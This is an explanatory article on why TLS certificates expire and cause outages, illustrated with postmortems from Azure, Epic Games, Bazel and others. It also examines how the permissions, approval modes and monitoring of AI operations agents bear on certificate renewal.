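# What certificate expiry outages teach about handing infrastructure operations to AI agents

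## How certificates expire, how changes reach production, and what operations agents do

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic, including everything behind an https address. A TLS certificate is a signed file that lets a client program, such as a browser or phone app, check that it has reached the right server. After the certificate's end date, clients refuse to connect, and the service is down for them even if all its machines are working. Operators know this date from the day they receive the file, but expired certificates still cause large outages, often because a person expected an automatic system to renew the certificate and the system depended on a person to do it.

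Cloud companies now sell AI systems, called operations agents, that do part of this work. An agent reads the state of production (the systems that serve real users) and chooses actions to keep it working or get it working again. It could prevent the next expiry outage or cause one in a new way, depending on how certificates get onto servers and what the agent is allowed to change.

### What a client checks

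When a client opens a connection, the server sends its certificate, a file containing the server's domain name, a public key, a start date, an end date, and the signature of the certificate authority, the organisation that issued it. The client traces that signature to a root certificate that came with the browser or operating system. It checks that the name in the certificate matches the name it wanted. It also has the server sign part of the exchange to prove that it holds the private key matching the public key. Finally, it checks that the time on its own clock falls between the start and end dates. If any check fails, the client ends the connection before it sends a password or a payment.

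The expiry date limits how long clients rely on facts that the authority vouched for on one particular day. Since then the domain may have changed hands, or someone may have copied the private key, though the certificate remains cryptographically sound even after it expires. Authorities publish lists of certificates they have revoked, but they may drop an entry once the certificate has expired. A client that accepted expired certificates could therefore accept one whose key had been stolen and have no way to find out. The client also cannot tell whether the owner forgot to renew or has gone.

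A system shows no sign that a certificate is about to expire. Disks fill up and response times rise gradually, but a certificate works normally until its last second and then fails for every new connection. Open connections usually survive because the client checks the certificate only at the start, which can make it hard to tell when the outage began. A person using a browser may be able to click past a warning page, but a payment terminal doesn't offer that option.

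### Renewal with ACME, and where it stops

Most automatic renewal uses ACME, the Automatic Certificate Management Environment, a protocol that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard in 2019. The operator runs a renewal program, which talks to the certificate authority with no person involved. From start to finish the work has five steps:

1. Request. The renewal program, which has an account with the authority, sends the list of domain names it wants on the certificate.
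2. Proof of domain control. The authority replies with a random token for each name. The program either puts a file containing the token at a fixed web address under that domain, or adds a record derived from the token to the domain's DNS entries (the public directory that turns names into network addresses). The authority then fetches the file or looks up the record. Only someone who controls the domain's web server or its DNS can pass.
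3. Issue. The program sends the authority a public key, the authority signs a certificate for it, and the program downloads the result.
4. Installation. Something copies the new certificate and its private key to every machine that presents it, which may include web servers, load balancers (machines that spread traffic over many servers) and mail gateways.
5. Reload. Each server program loads the new file. Many web servers read the certificate into memory when they start, and keep using that copy until they restart or receive an instruction to reload.

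The standard covers requesting a certificate, proving control of the domain, and issuing and downloading the certificate. It doesn't cover copying the certificate to where it is used or reloading the server, so operators rely on their own scripts or on add-ons to the renewal program for those steps.

An operator can renew a certificate without putting it into use. The renewal program may run on one machine while users receive the certificate from a load balancer in front of it. The script that copies the certificate to each server may miss one that was added last month. Or the new file may reach every server, but the web server may keep using the old certificate it has in memory. In each case, the renewal log correctly records a success, because the authority did issue a new certificate.

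The mistake also stays hidden at first because the old certificate still works. Renewal programs commonly run when about a third of a certificate's lifetime remains, so with a 90-day certificate the outage comes about 30 days after the failed installation, when the connection between the two is easy to miss.

### From 398 days to 47

These steps will soon run much more often. The limits in the table below come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). The forum is a voluntary group of certificate issuers and of companies, mostly browser makers, whose software relies on certificates. Apple proposed the change. Among the issuers, 25 voted yes, five abstained and none voted no. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes.

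| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority may reuse a domain check | Fewest renewals per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 0.9 |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 1.8 |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 3.7 |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 7.8 |

Each limit applies only to new certificates, so a 398-day certificate issued in early March 2026 can stay in service until April 2027. The ten-day limit on reusing proof of domain control may matter as much as the 47-day limit on certificate lifetime. Until now, an operator could prove control of a domain once and reuse that proof for about a year. From 2029, almost every renewal will need new proof, and anyone who still edits DNS records by hand to provide it will have to do so about once a month.

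The ballot's main reason for shorter lifetimes is that a certificate records facts as they stood on the day of issue, and those facts can change. Someone who used to own a domain, or a contractor who once had the key, can impersonate the site until the old certificate expires. Shorter lifetimes also limit the harm when an authority issues a certificate by mistake, and they let the web replace a cryptographic algorithm faster if researchers find a weakness in it. Revocation should in principle handle a bad certificate sooner, but the CA/Browser Forum considers the lists and lookup services behind it too slow and patchy to depend on. By contrast, it says, "Certificate validity periods, and their enforcement by relying parties, are incredibly reliable." That is a fair point about security, but the same reliable enforcement is why a missed renewal takes a service down so completely.

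The ballot mentions better automation only as a side benefit and cautions that it is no panacea. Simple arithmetic seems to support that caution. An organisation with 1,000 certificates needed at least 920 or so renewals a year under the 398-day limit, and will need about 7,800 under the 47-day limit. If one installation in a thousand fails unnoticed, the organisation would have roughly one hidden failure a year under the old limit and eight under the new one. Shorter lifetimes will probably eliminate forgotten manual renewals, because no team will do thousands of them by hand, while giving faults in the automation many more chances to occur.

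The rules also cover only publicly trusted certificates for servers on the internet. A company that signs its own certificates for traffic between its internal machines can still make them valid for ten years, and everyone who installed them may have left by the time they expire.

The ballot also describes a deadline that comes without notice. Under certain circumstances an authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours, and the forum infers that operators should be able to replace any certificate within a day. The forum concedes that practice has not always met this standard.

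### Configuration pushes

Installing a certificate gives a running system a new file to use. It is a small example of a configuration push, which sends changed settings, rather than new program code, to running systems. Operators also push routing rules, firewall lists, traffic limits, and switches that turn features on or off.

A software release normally goes through a build, automatic tests and a gradual rollout, and may take hours or days to reach every machine. A configuration push can reach all of them in seconds or minutes. Operators want that speed because they use configuration to block attacks and turn off broken features. But the tests that passed before the last release ran with the old settings. A new value can send a program down an untested path and trigger a bug that has been in the code for months without causing harm. Because the code did not change that day, engineers who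 look for a bad release will not find one. In practice, the distinction between code and configuration is not always clear. Some teams review and test settings just as they do code, and some settings, such as rules for detecting malicious traffic, behave much like programs.

This matters for operations agents because many of the quick repairs they can make are configuration changes, such as adding capacity, changing a route or raising a limit. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of research on such agents, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) give the example of the service mesh, a software layer that carries traffic between a company's own services. An agent can use the same interface to inspect certificates and routes or to change where traffic goes. The survey concludes that read and write permissions have to stay separate.

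### The agent's loop

When an alert fires, an operations agent reads logs (records of events) and metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use or error rates), forms a hypothesis about the cause, acts or suggests an action, and checks whether the action worked. Older automation also reacts to alerts, but it follows the same steps each time. According to Zhao and colleagues, the difference is that an agent chooses what to look at next. If the first readings fit two explanations, it can run a query to distinguish them, or stop and call a person.

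They write the choice as a formula. With words in place of most of their symbols, it is:

$$\text{decision}_t \sim \pi(\text{causes},\ \text{observations},\ \text{dependencies},\ \text{knowledge},\ \text{tools},\ \text{permissions})$$

At time $t$, the agent may decide to run a query or a test, take an action, call for help or stop. It chooses using a rule called its policy, $\pi$, based on the candidate causes and observations so far, the map of service dependencies, background knowledge such as past incidents, the available tools and its permissions. Any action must belong to $A_t^{\text{allowed}}$, the set of actions the agent may take without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of the cause, but it cannot enlarge that set.

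*Execute mitigations*, a page in Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent, gives an example in which an alert reports high memory use on a production service at 3:47 a.m. The agent finds memory at 94% after a two-hour climb, sees no recent deployments, and retrieves a past incident in which a restart helped. It proposes a restart, a person approves, and the agent reports memory at 42% and the incident resolved.

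The last step is weaker than it looks because restarting a program empties its memory whatever the cause, so a low reading just afterwards is little evidence of whether the problem will return. Zhao and colleagues describe a nearly identical case in which the cause is known. A new release of a payment service stores data without limit, memory fills, calls slow down, and other services retry, which adds to the load. A restart helps for a while. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but recovery is complete only once response times and the queues of waiting work are back to normal.

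For an expired certificate, the loop might start when error rates jump and the logs show clients refusing the certificate. The agent might hypothesize that the renewal failed, or that it succeeded but the server never loaded the new file. It can tell which by comparing the end date of the certificate on disk with the end date of the one the server presents. If the file is new and the server still presents the old certificate, a reload should fix the problem, and the agent can check by opening a new connection from outside.

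### Three levels of authority

An agent's authority is what it may do, and there are three levels. A read-only agent can query logs, metrics and settings but cannot change anything. An agent with authority to propose prepares a specific change for a person to make. An agent with write authority changes production itself. Many products ask a person to approve each write before the agent carries it out. The agent still has write authority in this arrangement, and safety depends on whether the software actually blocks each write until someone approves it.

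Zhao and colleagues use a finer scale of five levels, from programs that only score data they receive up to controllers that detect and repair faults on their own within fixed bounds. They rank each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision, so a system does not rank higher just because its model is larger or more fluent. Their audit, with a cutoff of August 2026, covers 22 published systems built on language models. Fourteen only advised a person, who did everything else. Six ran their own queries but could not change anything. Two could make changes within narrow limits, but neither had evidence from a controlled comparison in production.

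Some vendors promise much more. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reported on a broadcast interview with Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of the startup NeuBird AI, whose new product puts an agent in charge of outage response. Ramakrishnan said the product could find and help roll out a security patch, with the customer's approvals, in "milliseconds to seconds". No person can read and approve a patch in milliseconds, so the approvals are presumably rules that the customer set beforehand.

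### What the AWS and Microsoft agents may do by default

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made its DevOps Agent generally available on 31 March 2026 and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent (AWS, 2026). At first the agent only investigated and made recommendations, and AWS advised customers who wrote their own access rules to grant it read-only permissions. According to AWS's *Document history*, the agent gained write authority on 25 August, when AWS documented "directed actions", which are operations that an operator asks the agent to carry out.

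Directed actions are off until the customer turns them on. Takayama (2026) tested them in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* and found that turning them on takes two separate steps: registering a role, which is a set of permissions for the agent to use, and switching on agent actions. The ready-made role allows nearly everything outside identity and account management, for what AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) calls "operator-approved mutations". But a person must approve every change, and the agent then receives temporary credentials for that one operation, provided that the operation is on AWS's list of supported actions. The agent refuses some requests even with approval, including deletions and changes to the boundaries on its own permissions.

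Takayama's test shows how these layers interact. In one demonstration, a missing firewall rule cut an application off from its database. The agent worked out a repair but could not run it, because the role allowed adding the rule but the supported list did not include that action. In another, the fault was a missing network route. Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route, and the application recovered. Whether the agent can replace a certificate would depend on the same list, since the role does not block AWS's certificate service. As of December, AWS's product page still described the agent as proposing the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and running nothing before approval.

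Azure SRE Agent (short for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running) also starts with only Reader access, so it can't change anything until the customer assigns it a role that allows it to. When it lacks a permission, it can ask to use a user's temporarily, but only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve the request.

A separate setting, the run mode, controls whether the agent asks before acting. In Review mode, it shows the proposed change with buttons to approve or deny. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. The default is unclear. Microsoft's *Run modes* calls Review the default and recommends it for production incidents, but a table on the same page lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans, which are the customer's instructions for handling a type of alert. An earlier version of the page listed those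 plans under Review, with a global limit that kept everything in Review until someone raised it.

A new agent can do little harm under either version, because it can only read. But if someone grants it a write role to try one repair, and the later table is right, every incident response plan still on its default setting could then change production without approval. An operator should check the setting on each plan rather than rely on the documented default.

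In Review mode, the buttons appear only for changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails or post messages without them. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* describes rules that customers can add for individual tools. An "ask" rule pauses the agent in Review mode, but in Autonomous mode the system approves the request automatically. Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation, which lets the tool run immediately, even in Review mode, unless an administrator has banned it globally.

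Microsoft has been expanding what the agent can see faster than what it can change. Microsoft announced at its Ignite 2026 conference that the agent can also investigate systems on AWS and Google Cloud, according to its *azure sre agent* blog. Google Cloud connections start with read access, and a new version inside Azure Container Apps, a service for running applications, is read-only and asks before it reads anything.

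The main agent has fixed limits too. It never runs delete commands, it respects locks that customers place on resources, and it blocks every command for Key Vault, the Azure service in which customers store passwords, keys and certificates. The block prevents the agent from exposing credentials, but it also prevents the agent from using those commands to renew a certificate in the vault. The agent can still restart a web service to load a new certificate.

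## Finding every certificate and who is responsible for renewing it

An operations agent can manage only the certificates that it can find or that someone has listed for it, so handing over renewals starts with an inventory. For each certificate, the inventory records every server that presents it, the conditions that must be met for renewal to succeed, and who has to act if renewal fails.

Many organisations have no list of all their certificates and who is responsible for renewing them. Dodson, Haag and colleagues (2020), in *Securing Web Transactions*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explain why it is hard to keep one. A large organisation may have tens of thousands of certificates. The central team that understands them usually has one to three people, who lack access to most of the servers. The people who run the servers install the certificates but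 tend to know little about them.

Microsoft, Epic Games and the Bazel team at Google all had automation for certificates when they had the outages described below, and in each case the staff and the automation depended on each other.

### Azure Storage, February 2013

In 2013 Microsoft's cloud storage used the same three certificates in every region, one each for blobs (files), tables (simple databases) and queues (messages between programs). An internal service called the Secret Store held them so that staff never had to handle the private keys.

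According to Microsoft's root cause analysis, the store scanned its certificates every week and, starting 180 days before one expired, sent notices to the team that owned it. The team then obtained a new certificate, put it into the next build of its service, and updated the store's database. Teams across Azure did this hundreds of times a month.

The storage team updated all three certificates in the store on 7 January 2013, more than six weeks before they expired, and included them in a coming release. But nobody flagged the release as containing certificates, so it waited behind higher-priority releases. Meanwhile, the expiry notices stopped because the store now held certificates with later end dates.

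That day, the team had handed the certificates to the release process and could expect a warning from the store if anything went wrong. But the release process prioritized certificates only if a person set the flag, and the store's warnings depended on a database entry that a person had just changed. Nothing compared the certificates in the store with the ones on the servers.

On 22 February the blob certificate expired at 12:29:53 Pacific time, the queue certificate at 12:31:22 and the table certificate at 12:32:52. Within three minutes, encrypted access to Azure storage had failed everywhere. Unencrypted connections still worked, and some customers kept their services running by switching to them, which meant sending data without encryption. Products built on the storage also failed. InfoQ's *Expired SSL Certificates Break Azure and TFS* reported a nine-hour outage of Team Foundation Service,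 Microsoft's hosted tool for software teams.

Monitoring detected the failure at 12:44, and by 13:15 engineers knew the cause and were pursuing several repairs at once. The new certificates already existed, but another piece of automation, the Fabric Controller, made them awkward to install by hand. It installs software on Azure's servers and restores any server that departs from its specified state. The normal route, a full release, took many hours to roll out worldwide.

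The engineers wrote a special update process and found several faults while testing it until 18:22. They started with the US West data centre at 19:20, had it working by 20:50, and finished the remaining storage servers at 22:45. Microsoft declared the service restored at 00:09. A full release, which updated the specified state to match the repair, ran until the following evening.

The company had held good certificates for 46 days and then needed more than ten hours to install them. An inventory with a single "current certificate" column would have been wrong throughout those 46 days. An inventory needs to record the certificate in the store separately from the certificate each server presents.

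Microsoft decided to check the servers as well as the store, and to look for ways to give regions and services separate certificates with different expiry dates. It also decided to treat any production certificate with less than three months left as an incident. That threshold suited certificates that lasted a year or more, but it is longer than the life of a 47-day certificate.

### Epic Games, April 2021

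Microsoft had its certificates on a list with an owner, but Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had a wildcard certificate that its monitoring did not cover. A wildcard certificate is valid for every name directly under a domain, and hundreds of Epic's production services used this one to connect to each other.

Epic Games' *Expiration Date 4-6-2021* (2021) explains how the company missed the expiring certificate. Its monitoring covered only certificates under domains that someone had entered, and nobody had entered this internal domain. Epic also had a system that could have renewed the certificate automatically. Staff had noticed earlier in the year that automatic renewal was off for this certificate, but nobody had prioritized turning it on.

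Unlike with Azure, the failure here can't be traced to a single day. Staff relied on the monitor for as long as the certificate existed, but it covered only what they had entered. The company concluded that "we believed that we were more protected than we actually were".

The certificate expired at 12:00 UTC on 6 April, and traffic between Epic's back-end systems almost stopped. Players could not log in, and some lost their connection in the middle of a game. Someone reported the problem at 12:06. Engineers found the expired certificate at 12:12 and had a new one at 12:37. AWS's certificate service then took another 5 to 15 minutes to spread it across the load balancers. The outage would have lasted about an hour, but the expiry had set off two other failures, and full recovery did not come until 17:35.

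One involved the Epic Games Launcher, the program players use to buy and start games on their computers. When a request fails, a client should wait longer before each retry, typically doubling the wait. One bug made the launcher's wait grow too slowly, and another made it retry forever. By 12:46 millions of launchers were sending requests at once. Requests reached 28 times their normal level, and new connections reached 3,200 times theirs.

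Each server keeps a table of its open connections, and those tables filled up. The servers then dropped all kinds of network traffic, including traffic to an internal cache, so the engineers suspected the cache. An alarm for the full tables had gone off, but its text didn't include the effects of a full table. Epic more than doubled the number of servers, and the new ones filled up immediately. A firewall rule meant to hold back traffic let too much through. The engineers then shifted traffic away with load-balancer settings and raised the table limits, and the launcher service began to recover at 15:12.

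As the launchers came back online, a surge of traffic reached Epic's online store, which started extra servers at 15:34 to handle it. Those servers delivered broken pages. The day before, a faulty change to Epic's release process had overwritten the software package that new servers load, without changing its version label. The older servers worked normally because they had started before the change. Every server reported the same version, so the engineers didn't find the mismatch until 16:57. They corrected it at 17:22.

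Epic thinks that if the first outage had been shorter, there might not have been enough launchers retrying to overload the service. This is a good reason to record in the inventory how to replace a certificate quickly, as well as when to renew it. The number of services that share a certificate also matters. Dodson and colleagues advise against wildcard certificates, and Epic decided to reduce the number of systems affected when any one certificate fails.

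### Bazel, December 2025

Bazel is a free tool, developed mainly by Google, that builds programs from source code. Its certificate process was more automated than Microsoft's or Epic's because Google Cloud both renewed the certificate and installed it, and had done so without trouble for more than two years. The times below come from Bazel's postmortem.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February 2023 | The team sets up one certificate for all its subdomains on Google Cloud, among them docs-staging.bazel.build |
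| 30 October 2025 | The team removes docs-staging, which it no longer uses, from DNS |
| About 26 November | Automatic renewal starts and fails repeatedly, with no notification |
| 26 December, 07:35 | The certificate expires and builds start to fail |
| 09:00 | The first user reports arrive |
| 12:15 | A team member in Munich, who is on leave, sees a report and posts it in the team's chat |
| 15:08 | A team member in New York starts to investigate |
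| 20:31 | A new certificate is working everywhere |

Google-managed certificates last 90 days, and renewal begins about a month before they expire. Google issues the new certificate only if it can reach every domain on the certificate. Once docs-staging was gone, Google could not renew the certificate for any of the other domains.

The handover failed on 30 October, when someone deleted the DNS record and left the certificate to renew automatically, as the team had done since 2023. The renewal could now succeed only if a person first made a new certificate with a shorter list of domains, because Google Cloud doesn't allow edits to the list on an existing one. The team's documentation did not mention this, and no check ensured that the certificate's domains matched the DNS records.

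The domains that failed supplied Bazel itself, the registry of packages that Bazel projects depend on, and copies of popular source code. Automatic build systems often start each build on a blank machine, so many had no saved copies and stopped at the first download. EngFlow's *December 2025 Bazel Central Registry Outage* (2026) describes how users shared settings that fetched the same files from GitHub. These settings got many builds working again, though some projects used add-ons with the failed addresses written into them.

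More than half of the 13 hours passed before anyone was free to work on the repair. The certificate had expired in the middle of the night in New York, on a public holiday in Munich, and the person who knew the system best was unavailable. The New York engineers then opened the emergency instructions, which were to install a certificate manually through a system Google had already deprecated. The procedure also required a permission that only certain colleagues could grant, and they were on holiday.

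After that, the engineers went through the documented causes one at a time, because Google Cloud did not report why a new certificate had failed to become active. Each attempt could take up to 45 minutes. A certificate that showed a failure status could also turn out to be fine half an hour later, so they could not tell when to give up. The solution was to attach the certificate to two target proxies, the parts of the load balancer that present it to users. One was for IPv4 addresses and the other for the newer IPv6 addresses.

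The team had had a similar outage before, which EngFlow dates to 2022. Notes from that outage helped a great deal with the repair. The team had also written an action item after it to set up alerts for certificate expiry, but nobody had done it. Epic's staff had likewise identified the missing automatic renewal before their certificate expired. Each team had written down the work that would probably have prevented its outage.

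### Finding the certificates

Dodson and colleagues list several ways to fill an inventory. An operator can import records from its certificate authorities, which is quick but covers only the authorities the operator knows about. It can scan its network addresses for the certificates they present, which also turns up certificates from authorities nobody approved. It can log in to servers and read their settings to find where each certificate and key is stored. Someone has to enter the details by hand for machines that none of these methods reach, such as a backup system that is switched off.

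Using at least two methods improves coverage, and differences between their results often reveal faults. An import from the Secret Store would have listed Azure's new certificates from 7 January, while a network scan would have found the old ones still in service. At Epic, a list from AWS's certificate service would have included a wildcard certificate that the domain-based monitor had never checked. Public logs of newly issued certificates can provide another list, but they mostly cover public authorities and are little help with internal certificates like Epic's.

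### What a renewal depends on

The guide's recommended record has 19 fields, including the domain names, the dates, the issuing authority, the places where the certificate is in use, the owner and the people to contact. It has no field for the conditions a renewal needs to succeed. That omission probably made sense in 2020. Among the causes of expiry that Dodson and colleagues list are an administrator who forgets the certificate, ignores the notices, moves to another job, or installs the new file on only some of the servers. People make those mistakes when they do the renewal themselves, and nobody at Bazel made any of them.

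OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that makes tools for monitoring software, had an outage much like Bazel's. On 25 September 2025, the address that serves its packages for the Go programming language stopped working. That July, a security researcher had pointed out that the project's domain lacked a CAA record, a DNS entry that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it. The project added a record naming Let's Encrypt, which issued the certificate for its main website. But the Go address ran on a Google platform that few of the project's members had ever used, and that platform got its certificates from Google's own authority. The new record excluded Google's authority and so blocked a renewal two months later.

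The Haskell infra team's *Incident* describes a similar case, in which many of the Haskell programming language's websites shared one certificate. Automatic renewal failed for a month because of conflicting settings at two outside providers. Some of those settings were apparently left over from unfinished migrations. The errors were in the logs, but the team had no alert on them.

In all three projects, someone made a change that seemed unrelated to certificates, and a renewal failed weeks later. An inventory can prevent this only if it lists the DNS and provider settings that each renewal depends on, and if people check it before changing them. Bazel now requires a new certificate with a matching list of domains whenever someone adds or removes a DNS record.

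### Who answers when renewal fails

Dodson and colleagues recommend that a group own each certificate, because people change jobs often and records lag behind. They suggest updating the group's membership within 30 business days of any change. If automated deployment tools install the certificate, the inventory should also name the group that runs those tools.

When a notice goes to a group, each member may assume that another is dealing with it. The usual solution is to have one person on duty at any time, with the rest of the group as backup. Bazel's outage suggests that someone in the group also has to be at work during holidays and already have the necessary permissions. OpenTelemetry had the same problem. Its few experts were asleep in the United States when the certificate expired, and nearly two hours passed before anyone got into the Google account. They found the cause 11 minutes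 later.

If an agent takes over the renewals, it should be listed in the field for how the certificate renews. The owner field should still name people, because it exists for when the automation fails.

### What an agent could have done for Bazel

No alert fired for Bazel between 26 November and 26 December, so an agent that only responded to alerts would have done nothing. It would have needed a standing task, such as checking every certificate's status once a day.

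With that task, it could have found the failed renewal before the outage. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot SSL certificates*, a certificate whose renewal has failed because of a DNS or load-balancer problem shows the status RENEWAL_FAILED, while the old certificate stays in service until it expires. One command displays this status, and another displays a status for each domain, which would presumably have pointed to docs-staging. The mismatch behind the failure was visible even earlier, because from 30 October the certificate listed a domain that was no longer in DNS. Comparing the certificate's domains with the DNS records could have revealed this 27 days before the first failed renewal and 57 days before the outage.

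An ordinary program could have detected all of this. After the outage, Bazel (2026) wrote a short script that connects to each domain on a list, reads the end date of its certificate and reports any that expire in fewer than 21 days. Bazel's *SSL Certificate Monitor* runs the script every morning and files an issue if it finds a problem. With these settings, the first warning would have come on 5 December, three weeks before the outage.

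The script depends on a list that someone has to maintain, as Epic's monitor did. If docs-staging had been on that list, the script would have reported a connection error the morning after the team removed the domain. Someone would probably have deleted the domain from the list, since the team had just retired it. The warning would have stopped, but the renewal would still have failed in November.

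An agent might have done better here by connecting the facts. It could have read the failed status, the missing DNS record and the history of DNS changes, then reported that renewal was failing because the certificate still listed a domain removed on 30 October. That report would have been useful because the cause was easy to get wrong. Surfing Complexity's *The dangers of SSL certificates* (2025) quotes a summary posted straight after the repair, in which a Bazel team member blamed "new subdomain additions". According to the later postmortem, the failure was caused by a removal.

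To write that message, the agent would have needed read access to the certificate's status, the load balancer, and the DNS records and their history. Making the repair requires much broader permissions. Google Cloud's *Use Google-managed SSL certificates* lists three options: a role that can edit the whole project, two administrator roles together, or a custom role with full control of certificates and target proxies. Even the custom role would let the agent delete the certificate users were depending on.

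With such a role, an agent could have caused the outage a month early. Attaching a new certificate means sending the target proxy a list of all the certificates it should use, and Google Cloud warns that this list replaces the old one. If the agent had listed only the new certificate, it would have removed the working one before the new one became active, which can take an hour. The safe order is to attach the new certificate alongside the old one, wait up to 60 minutes for it to become active, wait another 30 minutes for it to reach all of Google's servers, and then remove the old one.

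The waiting is itself a risk, because an agent that took an early failure status as final might have deleted the new certificate and started again, perhaps many times. Certificate authorities limit how many requests they accept, so these retries could have used up the requests needed for the correct repair. The agent might also have attached the certificate to only one of the two proxies, as the engineers seem to have done at first.

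The agent could also have misjudged the missing DNS record. For docs-staging, the right response was to leave the domain off the new certificate. But someone might delete a working website's record by accident, in which case it should be restored. The two cases look the same in DNS. The person who made the change could tell them apart immediately, so the agent should ask them.

For Bazel, an agent with read access and authority to propose a change would probably have been enough. The repair takes an hour or two, and the team had a month to do it. It's less clear that anyone would have acted on the agent's message. The team had left its own action item untouched since the earlier outage, and an issue filed by an agent could also have gone unread.

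### A worked inventory entry

The entry below is for Bazel's shared certificate as it might have stood on 29 October 2025, the day before the team removed docs-staging. The technical details come from Bazel and Google Cloud. The rows on the owner, permissions and escalation are invented, because each team has to decide those for itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Certificate | Shared Google-managed certificate for the bazel.build subdomains on Google Cloud |
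| Domains | releases, bcr, mirror, docs-staging, and every other name on the certificate |
| End date in Google Cloud | 26 December 2025, 07:35 UTC |
| End date that users receive | The same; last checked from outside on 29 October, over IPv4 and IPv6 |
| Where it is in use | Two target proxies on the load balancer, one for IPv4 and one for IPv6 |
| What fails if it expires | Nearly all Bazel builds that lack saved copies of their downloads |
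| How it renews | Automatically by Google, starting about 26 November |
| What renewal depends on | DNS for every listed domain points to the load balancer and nowhere else; any CAA record allows an authority that Google uses; both proxies have the certificate attached |
| Before changing any of these | Create a new certificate with the correct domains, and keep the old one attached until the new one works |
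| Owner | Bazel infrastructure group, with one person on duty, including on public holidays |
| Permissions | Everyone on duty already has the two administrator roles; two people in different countries can grant them |
| Escalation | If users still receive the old end date on 5 December, page the person on duty; on 12 December, page the group's manager |
| Emergency replacement | Written steps, allowing 90 minutes; someone outside the group last followed them in September 2025 |

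Whoever planned to remove docs-staging could have searched the inventory for that name, found this entry and made the new certificate first. Even without the search, the escalation row would have left three weeks for the repair.

The date of 5 December is a compromise. Dodson and colleagues suggest escalating to management and the incident team when a certificate has 30 days left and no replacement. Google starts renewing at about that point, so a 30-day rule would escalate renewals that were about to succeed. With 47-day certificates, it would trigger on the 17th day of each certificate's life. For certificates that last less than 60 days, the guide suggests renewing before 80 per cent of the lifetime has passed. For a 47-day certificate, that leaves a little over nine days to notice and fix a failure.

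With renewals that frequent, nobody will keep the dates in such a table current by hand. Software can fill in the domains, end dates and proxies from daily scans, and an agent could draft the row on dependencies from the provider's documentation and the current settings. The team still has to choose the owner, and somebody has to check now and then that the people listed in the owner row still work there and can log in.

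## Alerting on what users receive, not on whether the renewal job ran

Even a complete inventory can't prevent an outage unless someone learns of a failed renewal before the old certificate expires. Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, argues that certificates make this unusually hard. They give no gradual warning, and because expiry happens at a set time, an operator can't limit it to a few users first, the way it can with a software release. Automatic renewal also leaves a team with no practice at replacing a certificate by hand.

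A single certificate expires for everyone at once, but an operator can run a service on several servers whose certificates expire on different dates, as one of Hochstein's readers suggested for Bazel. The first expiry would then take down one server and warn the team about the rest, though only if client programs were built to try another server.

Other readers objected that ordinary monitoring solves the problem. Every common monitoring tool can read a certificate's end date, and one reader thought that warnings at ten days and five days would leave plenty of time to renew by hand. This is a good answer to the claim that there is no signal. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its book on running large services, recommends some black-box monitoring, which tests a service from outside as a user would see it. The chapter calls such tests "fairly useless" for imminent problems.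 Certificates are an exception because the server sends the end date to anyone who connects, so an outside check can predict the failure to the second.

Bazel had no such alert, so its outage doesn't count against the objection. The harder cases are those where the operator's monitoring gave no warning.

### Monitors that gave no warning

ImprovMX, a company that forwards email for its customers' domains, renewed its certificates automatically and used an outside service to monitor them. According to *Post Mortem* (Tse, 2026), staff made a mistake in April 2026 while replacing an access key that renewals depended on. Renewals began to fail, and nobody received an alert. The certificate for outgoing mail expired at 23:08 UTC on 14 May, and customers whose mail apps check certificates could no longer send mail.

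At 04:33 a report about departing customers mentioned the expired certificate. ImprovMX's owner, Matthew Tse, started investigating seven minutes later, found the cause by 04:52, and had new certificates on every server by 05:15. The outage lasted about six hours, and nobody at the company knew about it until the last 40 minutes.

Tse doesn't explain why the monitoring service gave no warning. It may have been designed for websites and never reached the mail server's certificate, because connections on the port that ImprovMX's customers used normally start unencrypted and then switch to TLS. ImprovMX decided to build its own monitoring and to add an alert for failed renewals.

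Certainly, a certificate authority, had monitors that ran throughout its failure. Industry rules require each authority to host test websites with valid, revoked and expired certificates so that browser makers can test how their software handles each kind. Certainly had six of these sites. In May 2026, a new version of the tool it used to obtain their certificates changed the tool's commands. Certainly's system installed the new version automatically, and renewals stopped working. The certificates expired on 8 June, and the "valid" and "revoked" sites then presented expired certificates for 23 days (djeffery, 2026, *Certainly*, bug 2052399 on Mozilla's public tracker).

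The monitors on the "valid" sites were set to ignore TLS errors. That setting is correct for sites that are supposed to have bad certificates, but on the "valid" sites it meant that any reply from the web server counted as success. Since 2025, the system had also reused its last certificate whenever it couldn't get a new one at its daily restart, to keep the sites up. Without that safety feature, the failed renewal would have taken the sites down and set off an alert. The system logged an error at each restart, but those errors didn't trigger alerts. Someone noticed the problem on 1 July, during a routine monthly review.

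A change elsewhere in the network can also break a monitor. In April 2021, a software company began routing its traffic through a content delivery network, a group of servers around the world that sit between users and the company's own machines. The move silently broke its certificate monitor, and the certificate for its customers' test environment expired. The outage lasted 43 minutes and didn't affect production. The company didn't explain how the monitor broke, but it may well have been connecting to the public address, where it would receive the delivery network's certificate and might never check the one on the company's servers.

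These cases can't show how often monitoring fails, because operators rarely write postmortems about outages that an alert prevented. But they do show a weakness in the objection, since a broken monitor sends no alerts, and neither does a working one when every certificate is healthy.

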